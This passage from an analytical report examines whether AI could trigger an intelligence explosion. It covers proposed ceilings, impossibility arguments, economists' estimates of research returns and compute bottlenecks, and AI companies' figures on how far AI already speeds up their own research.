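A more ordinary limit may stop any system long before it gets near a theoretical maximum. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, some much more permanent than others.

| Source of the ceiling | Why progress would stop there | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and can't predict every chaotic system | Nothing |
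| Available resources | The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy | Expansion into space, which is slow |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing | A different kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the same computing power | A different approach to AI |
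| Training data | Much human knowledge is unwritten or depends on context | New experience and experiments |
| The starting system | Flaws in the AI that begins the process may stall it early | A better starting point |

The ceilings in the lower rows are the ones that matter for the present path, since today's systems are neural networks that run on silicon chips and learn from a limited stock of data. Writers who describe the end of an intelligence explosion often consider only the top row and assume perfect rationality or something close to omniscience. Nobody has derived the height of any ceiling in the table from first principles. The ceilings are reasons to expect that growth will stop somewhere, but if it stops far above the human level, the events that people worry about could still happen.

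Walsh adds computational complexity to the list of possible limits. For some problems, the work doubles every time the problem gets one unit larger, so a computer a million times as fast can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time. Greater intelligence can't avoid this if an exact answer is required and every method of finding one takes that much work. But many practical problems don't need an exact answer, and human researchers face the same barrier with much slower equipment.

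### Who has the burden of proof?

Thorstad argues against the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by several orders of magnitude. He considers this claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before any evidence is considered, so its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence. He says explicitly that his reasons don't show an intelligence explosion is impossible.

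He uses world population to show how growth forecasts go wrong. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to past population figures and found that it went to infinity in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Anyone who fits such a curve to AI has to explain why it will hold over many orders of magnitude.

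Thorstad gives four more reasons for doubt. Good ideas get harder to find, and he argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Current chips are already close to physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Very large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance.

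Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the growth models already include this as β, and whether a growing AI workforce makes up for it has to be measured. His criticism is more damaging to Bostrom than to these models, because Bostrom suggested that difficulty might fall as systems improve. Bostrom's evidence was that computing power had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort behind each doubling had risen about eighteenfold.

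Thorstad illustrates a bottleneck with an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and one-tenth can't, so the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Such a bottleneck would end any runaway growth, but AI research could still speed up as much as tenfold. The limits on transistors apply to one type of hardware. They make a slowdown likely, but we can't tell from them how far above the human level it would come.

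The argument about performance depends on how performance is measured. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains in several fields, including in Elo ratings for chess and Go. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. Each gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds, and neither scale is the correct one. Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks defenders of an intelligence explosion to say which notion of intelligence they mean and why more of it would bring power over the world.

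Thorstad's standard of evidence is reasonable for the claim he attacks, but weaker claims need less evidence. An AI could make its owner dominant without being several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people or growing hyperbolically. Thorstad recognises that some writers argue for catastrophe without a singularity. He replies that they must do more to show that one system could dominate, because slower growth gives rivals time to compete and everyone else time to react. He is right, and this moves the dispute from the acceleration threshold to the order in which developers build such a system.

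*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a blunter form of the argument from history, writing that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion or any sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. To those who say that AI hasn't reached the threshold yet, it answers that performance has followed smooth curves as computing power increased, with no sign of a sudden change. But these curves relate performance to the resources that people put in, and don't measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which is what the threshold concerns. Sixty years without an explosion are also weak evidence if, for nearly all of that time, no machine could do the research that is supposed to cause one.

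El Louadi also reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as systems approach that limit, regardless of whether their ability to do research is improving.

### Proofs of impossibility

Some writers have argued that the threshold cannot be reached even in principle. Selmer Bringsjord argued that superintelligence would require a machine that computes more than ordinary computers can, and that an ordinary computer can never create such a machine. Chalmers replies that ordinary computation may be enough for minds as different as a mouse's and Einstein's, so there is no reason to think that a superintelligence would need more. Igor Aleksander argued that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could build something more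 intelligent. Chalmers replies that learning and artificial evolution can produce abilities that the designers don't understand.

Paquette (2020) made another argument of this kind in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*. He held that a system can't acquire knowledge by processing large amounts of data, because people must first teach it what words mean. He doubted that people could teach a system the equivalent of a high school education in less than a year. Language models have since learned to use words mainly by predicting text, and they answer school exam questions well. Paquette was wrong to assume that every system must learn the way children do.

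The most rigorous attempt at an answer is a theorem in Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019). The paper defines an agent as a set of true statements that a computer program could list. The agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, never acts, and has unlimited time to go through its list.

Alexander measures such an agent by the ordinals it can name. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past the infinite. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. He represents ordinals with computer programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. If a program prints only programs that stand for ordinals, it stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of those. So a program that prints only the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that endlessly prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and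 so on stands for ω. Naming larger ordinals takes increasingly inventive programs. He defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than all those for which it knows a program.

Agent A totally endorses agent B if A knows how to generate everything B knows by computer and also knows that all of it is true. Alexander proves that A must then be more intelligent than B:

1. A can find a program, P, that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal.
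2. A knows that B is always right, so A knows that everything P prints stands for an ordinal.
3. By the rule above, P itself stands for an ordinal, and A knows this too.
4. That ordinal is larger than any B can name, so A's score is higher than B's.

As a toy example, if B could name only the ordinals from 0 to 5, its score would be 6. P would stand for 6, so A's score would be at least 7.

Alexander applies this to machines that design machines. A designer knows its creation's code. It also wants the creation to be intelligent, so it should make sure that the creation believes no mathematical falsehoods, and will then know this. The designer therefore totally endorses the creation, so the creation must be less intelligent than the designer. If this argument were right, even a single step of self-improvement would be impossible.

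The proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to systems that developers improve by training and testing. These developers have the code, including the numbers that training produced, so they roughly meet the condition of knowing how to generate the system's output. But they don't know that everything the system would ever assert is true. They train it on some examples, test it on others and keep it if it does better than the last version. If a system makes no errors on 10,000 test statements, its true error rate could still be about 0.03%, and even if the rate is zero, the developers don't know that.

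Alexander describes an exception that removes the other condition, in which two designers could each write half of a system's code and keep it secret from the other, so that neither could totally endorse the result. But trained systems can escape the theorem without such secrecy. Everitt and colleagues also mention a theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that allows agents to be uncertain about mathematical facts and avoids similar logical obstacles when an agent reasons about an improved version of itself.

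The measure also ignores time. Because A has unlimited time, it gets credit for every conclusion it could reach by running B's code. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every step of a chess program and so play as well as it does, but would lose any real game on time. Similarly, a system could score below its designer on Alexander's scale and still outperform the designer at every task with a deadline.

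For readers who reject his measure, Alexander offers a corollary that doesn't mention it: there can be no infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. But a decreasing sequence can have any finite length, and 49 generations are enough for the hundredfold gain in Chalmers's argument.

The theorem's more useful implication is that if a creation is at least as intelligent as its designer on this scale, the designer can't both know its code and know that it is always right. Developers who build such a system have to trust it on weaker grounds than proof, which makes self-improvement riskier but doesn't prevent it.

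### Would a ceiling prevent dominance?

None of these arguments shows that AI must stop at or near the human level. Even if no system could ever think better than the best human experts, that wouldn't limit how much thinking one developer could do before others got the same system. A developer with enough computing power might run a million copies at 50 times human speed, which would give it 50 million expert-years of work every year. If a rival got the same system and the same computing power six months later, the leader would already have done 25 million expert-years of work.

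A ceiling would block the dominance argument only if it were lower than the dominance threshold. Some contests may have a ceiling that low. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and if a state's nuclear deterrent is similarly secure, no amount of intelligence would let a rival disarm that state safely. If the ceiling is higher than the threshold, the leader's head start could still decide the contest. The length of that head start depends on how close together the leading developers are and how fast they are improving, and nobody can work out either from principles.

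## Do estimates of research returns put AI above or below the threshold?

If AI does all the research on a fixed supply of compute, software progress accelerates when the returns ratio r is above 1. Economists' central estimates of r from the history of AI are mostly above 1, but the uncertainty is wide, and correcting for scarce compute is enough to bring them below 1.

### Estimates from papers and payrolls

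Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, a method in which systems learn by trial and error. They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field each year, and output by software efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If this year's models need a third as much compute as last year's to do equally well, efficiency has tripled. An r of 2 means doubling research input quadruples efficiency.

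Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, not yearly figures, so they assumed steady progress. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values for λ and β and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) build on these estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and list the 90% intervals. One runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the others, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1.

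Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because they miss unpublished work and ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves that research out.

Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while efficiency in the field grew about threefold. As continuous rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. About two-thirds of research money went on compute, so they gave compute a weight of 0.67. If staff get the remaining 0.33, then

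r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This estimate is below the threshold, while the estimate for language models based on paper counts is twice as high and above it. This estimate may be too low, because OpenAI also uses academic research, and academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

The result also depends on how fast efficiency has grown, and researchers disagree about this. The table changes only that rate and keeps OpenAI's inputs as above. The 4.5-month doubling time is the figure Chan and colleagues chose, and the other rows use estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

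| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.35 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.80 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 0.95 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.09 |
| Training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 1.6 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 |

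Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The estimates cover different years, so they are not strictly comparable. But they range from far below the threshold to far above it, and the whole difference comes from one input to the calculation.

### How quickly would progress accelerate?

Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, used the estimates to project how long successive doublings of efficiency would take. They averaged the central values for the three fields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is 1.39 and ε is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

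For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues took 4.5 months for the first doubling and rounded up to nine doublings:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After about a year and a half, AI software would therefore improve as much in five weeks as it now does in a year.

If r is instead 0.9, with β still at 1.01 and λ at 0.909, then ε is −0.10 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before. The pace has fallen by about a fifth after 17 months and by half after five years. Efficiency still rises 11-fold in the first 17 months, compared with about 370-fold when r is 1.39.

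The figure of 17 months depends on an implausible value of λ. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, even though some of them would duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and say that they can't reliably estimate λ and β separately from their data, though they hope that the ratio is still about right. But the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates, and how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The table shows this for three cases with the same r of 1.39 and the same first doubling.

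| λ | β | ε | Time until the pace is tenfold | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 37 months | 960,000-fold |

With a lower λ, software also has to improve much more before progress is ten times as fast. If software could improve only a thousandfold, progress would reach that speed in the first case but not in the other two. Chan and colleagues accept that physical and computational limits must eventually bring r below 1, and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

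The timetable also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in research labour that full automation would bring. That omission matters most when r is below 1. If r is 0.9 and automation immediately gives a company ten times as much research labour, progress starts at eight times today's pace and takes nearly eight months to slow to half that speed. By then efficiency has risen almost a thousandfold, which would take nearly four years at today's pace. In this model, an r slightly below 1 prevents lasting acceleration but still allows years of progress within months.

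### Does A measure the right thing?

All these calculations assume that the AI workforce grows in proportion to A. This is true if A measures inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a finished system needs to run, because halving the compute each AI researcher needs lets a company run twice as many. However, the existing estimates of r use training efficiency. Better training makes each system more capable but does not directly reduce the compute needed to run it, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the workforce, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

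Estimates of r could be too low or too high. If Tadepalli is right that adding workers can't make up for a lack of ability, gains in capability would expand the workforce by more than the model allows. Most estimates also leave out gains made after pretraining, such as those from giving a system better tools, and including them would raise r. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so an estimate that uses intelligence as the measure of output might give a lower r.

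### Gains that appear only at large scale

A stronger reason to think the estimates are too high is that AI companies greatly increased their compute during the years the data cover. Some of the progress attributed to research may have come from that added compute.

An earlier study had estimated that pretraining efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by removing important innovations from small models to see how much each contributed. They could account for less than a tenfold gain this way. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

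They then trained models of different sizes and found that the advantage of some innovations grows with scale. To reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, an LSTM, an older type of network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. For a harder target, which takes a larger training run, it needed 29 times as much, and at 2017 compute levels it needed about 77 times as much. The invention was the same in each case, so the increase came from using it at a larger scale. Other changes, such as a better method for adjusting a network during training, gave about the same advantage at every scale.

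Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a new algorithm that might double efficiency in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations but multiply it by 1,000 in a run of 10²⁵.

Historical estimates of r attribute all of this growth to researchers' work. But in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, compute would stay fixed, so larger training runs would not make old inventions more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem using an extreme model in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the company gets more compute.

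They also say this might be too pessimistic. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning larger training runs. If compute stopped growing, developers or their AI systems could look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount. There is little historical evidence on how well that search would go, since the leading companies have not yet had to rely on it.

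### Millions of researchers at once

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated research workforce might be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens per research task of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as current ones do.

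Jones's equation gives absurd results for an increase of this size. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast, so the next doubling of efficiency would take about 12 minutes instead of 4.5 months. No company could test its ideas in that time. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year.

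Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes a correction to account for the limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel at any time. This limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Part of the limit comes from experiments in which each step needs the result of the one before. The rest comes from coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine their results.

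An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. If the limit on parallel work rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result holds. If the limit rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the underlying technology, progress still explodes, but later. If the limit rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but does not make it keep accelerating.

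Trammell does not claim to know which case applies. AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people, because each new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. His argument weakens the inference from historical growth rates more than the case for a large initial speed-up, which he still expects.

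### Is compute a bottleneck?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI makes research labour abundant while compute stays fixed, the effect on progress depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. (Tadepalli's σ concerned different research tasks.) If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs increases its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. A high σ means the company can easily replace staff with compute, or compute with staff.

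The table shows how total research effort would rise if labour increased and compute did not. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula, with a weight of two-thirds on compute.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.20-fold | 1.26-fold | 1.30-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.5-fold | 4.6-fold | 20-fold |

The condition for an explosion is different in each column:

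- If σ is above 1, abundant labour can make up for scarce compute, and r must be above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps but counts only in proportion to its weight. If that weight is one-third, r must be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however much labour there is. Progress can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI labour.

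Ho and Whitfill apply the middle case to their own results by dividing their estimates of r by three. This puts all the central estimates below 1, with the highest falling from 1.9 to 0.63. Dividing by three would also put every r in the table of efficiency gains below 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one year between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Then they examined how the companies' ratio of compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper.

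The first specification treats labour and raw compute as the inputs to research. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies increased their compute per employee so much that their spending on compute still rose relative to their spending on staff. This is consistent with compute being able to replace labour, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

In the second, the inputs are labour and experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive even as compute got cheaper, because the largest runs grew quickly. Their cost rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as if staff could not replace them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless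 without extra experiments.

Depending on the specification, the same data therefore put AI either in the case where r is decisive or in the case where it hardly matters. Whitfill and Wu do not say which answer is right. If the first specification were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate, but it did. The second relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. A ratio that was wrong but constant would not affect either estimate. But the assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level every year, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

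The underlying disagreement is whether experiments must be large. If researchers can learn what works at full scale from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. A constant advantage would not change the condition for an explosion, but a steadily growing one would loosen the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed, but they think steady improvement is plausible because researchers already extrapolate from very small runs for some purposes.

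Even if a ceiling does limit the speed of software progress, it might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, and extra labour could not speed it up further. A company with that speed-up would make as much progress each month as it previously made in two and a half years.

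Compute would also not stay fixed for long. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years, hardware improves too. That simulation supports a slower explosion than the one Chan and colleagues calculate, and it leaves out rigid bottlenecks.

### Data, difficult tasks and waiting

Chan and colleagues consider three other obstacles, for which there is less evidence. One is training data, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have got around this in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this method because agents can test a change and measure the result, whereas tests in biology are slow and expensive.

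Another obstacle is that some research tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues rely on Davidson and colleagues' result about fast automation, which shows only that such tasks need not prevent an explosion. Nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

The last is waiting time, on which there is no direct evidence. Training runs can take three months or more. The nine doublings in the 17-month calculation would take at least 27 months if each needed a new three-month run. Developers could avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently so that shorter runs were enough. It is unclear how much of the delay these methods could avoid.

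Chan and colleagues conclude that a path to a software-driven explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence. The estimates support this modest claim. They don't support the stronger claim that an explosion is the most likely result of full automation, because the outcome depends on σ, and the only direct measurements of σ contradict each other.

### How far do current gains fall short?

The estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while humans still do much of the work. In their model, it is if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

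1. the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, including compute;
2. the proportional rise in research effort when AI becomes one unit more capable;
3. the rise in capability when software becomes more efficient.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. With these values, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made research more productive by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

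To estimate the actual gain, they compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same range.

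The true figure may be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains, and research that also needs compute speeds up less than its engineers do. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the value of a point has been increasing, so their comparison is weak evidence about the newest models.

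The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest of the collected estimates, the return to research is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to 7%, so the estimated 9% would already be enough. If research effort is growing faster than assumed, the required gain rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort may be growing faster.

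Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing number, the increase in research effort per index point, without surveys. Older data imply that one more point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more compute for running AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to such compute gives the increase in effort. The increase would reach 15% only if that share were at least half, and no company publishes the share.

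An experiment by METR suggests that the returns to spending on AI agents for research currently diminish quickly. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

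In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Chan and colleagues, citing the same calculation, say newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. It is reasonable to expect the gap to narrow, but plausible changes to the inputs move both figures too much for the calculation to show when it might close.

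### Experiments that could settle r and σ

Research and compute grew together, so more historical data of the same kind would not separate their effects. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves a model. Researchers could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in larger ones, and measure how much past progress came from better data.

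An experiment to measure σ would need to change the amount of labour by a large factor. If a company doubled its researchers without adding compute, research effort would rise by 20% with σ at 0.5 and by 30% with σ at 2.58. Ordinary variation between teams could hide that difference. With a hundred times as many researchers and the same compute, research effort would be 1.5 times as great with σ at 0.5 and 20 times as great with σ at 2.58. No company could hire that many people for a test, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

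Trammell proposes having larger and larger groups of agents work on the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, for a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show the current limit on parallel research. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit can rise. Without a fixed period, the results would mix the effects of crowding among researchers with those of the problem's growing difficulty.

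Companies could also improve the estimates by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, and for how much research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI researchers. They also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity.

Small experiments don't show whether their results carry over to the largest models, which is part of what researchers need to know. Testing this directly takes as much compute as a leading company's main training run. Few organisations could run such a test, and most of them are the companies whose progress it would measure.

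## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how they use AI in their own research. Some measure what share of the work AI does, others how much more each researcher produces, and a few how fast the company's models are improving. A large share of the work is not in itself evidence of faster progress, because a company can hand most of its work to AI while its models improve hardly any faster than before.

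### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines of production code that it could trace to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and the count leaves out scripts and experimental code. With those included, Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more. The count gives a routine line the same weight as one that makes a new training method work, and it excludes research that isn't code.

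In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which Chan and colleagues cite. Between March and August, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. This measure is closer to the automation threshold because it covers more than code. But the share can rise even if people keep doing all the work they did before. If a team did 100 tasks a month and its agents added 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, the agents' share would be 26% and the people would be as busy as before. Extra work like this is common. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they would otherwise have left undone.

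OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. Because the figure measures running time, a researcher who keeps four agents running all day adds four agent-workdays even if the agents produce nothing useful. An agent that takes two hours to solve a problem that would take a person two days adds only a quarter of an agent-workday. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against reading the figure as an estimate of research labour, the quantity L in Jones's equation.

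OpenAI's spending figures suggest that a new model can quickly change how researchers work. The median researcher was using about $150 of AI a day in early July and more than $600 by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who noticed the increase, guesses that it came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers put the new model to work within weeks, long before its public release.

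### Why the remaining tasks set the pace

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part used to take. Suppose a team needs 100 days to test an idea. It spends 25 days writing code, 25 deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and 50 waiting for training runs.

| What AI does | Days per idea | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | none |
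| Writes 90% of the code, which people check in half the time they would have needed to write it | 89 | 1.13 times |
| Writes all the code instantly, with no checking | 75 | 1.33 times |
| Also decides what to test and interprets the results instantly | 50 | 2 times |
| Also finds a way to learn as much from runs a quarter as long | 12.5 | 8 times |

The team in the second row could truthfully report that AI wrote 90% of its code, although its research was only 13% faster. Even if AI did all the thinking as well, the team would still wait 50 days for its training runs.

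Anthropic has already run into the problem in the second row. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so the company has Claude check every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

Compute also appears to be scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra models for security reasons, and the compute going to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% over the following week. Researchers made up about 85% of the drop by running experiments on other models, so they evidently had worthwhile experiments waiting for compute.

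The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a team can't change how it does research to take advantage of faster coding. Researchers might test more ideas at once or write better tools for analysing results. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, shows that the assumption fits badly with Anthropic's data. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code were useful only in fixed proportion to their other work, they could at most double their output of code. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Either researchers have found ways to turn extra code into extra research, or much of the extra code is of little use.

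### How much more researchers produce

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median answer was a fourfold gain, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than that.

There is good reason to discount such answers. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, programmers who used AI believed it had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the way the questions were framed and the difficulty people have judging their own productivity.

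Kwa estimates the speedup from code output instead of surveys. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest version of his model, research output is the square root of code output multiplied by the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

The answer barely changes if code is a poorer substitute for other work. Researchers would then have shifted time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding much faster. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast and take up only 17% of their time. With the hours this freed for other work, their research output would still rise 2.75-fold.

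The estimate is more sensitive to how useful the code is. In METR's trial, ten programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same task, the middle of that range, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing programs they hardly need and wouldn't have bothered with before, or coding more because it has become more fun. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

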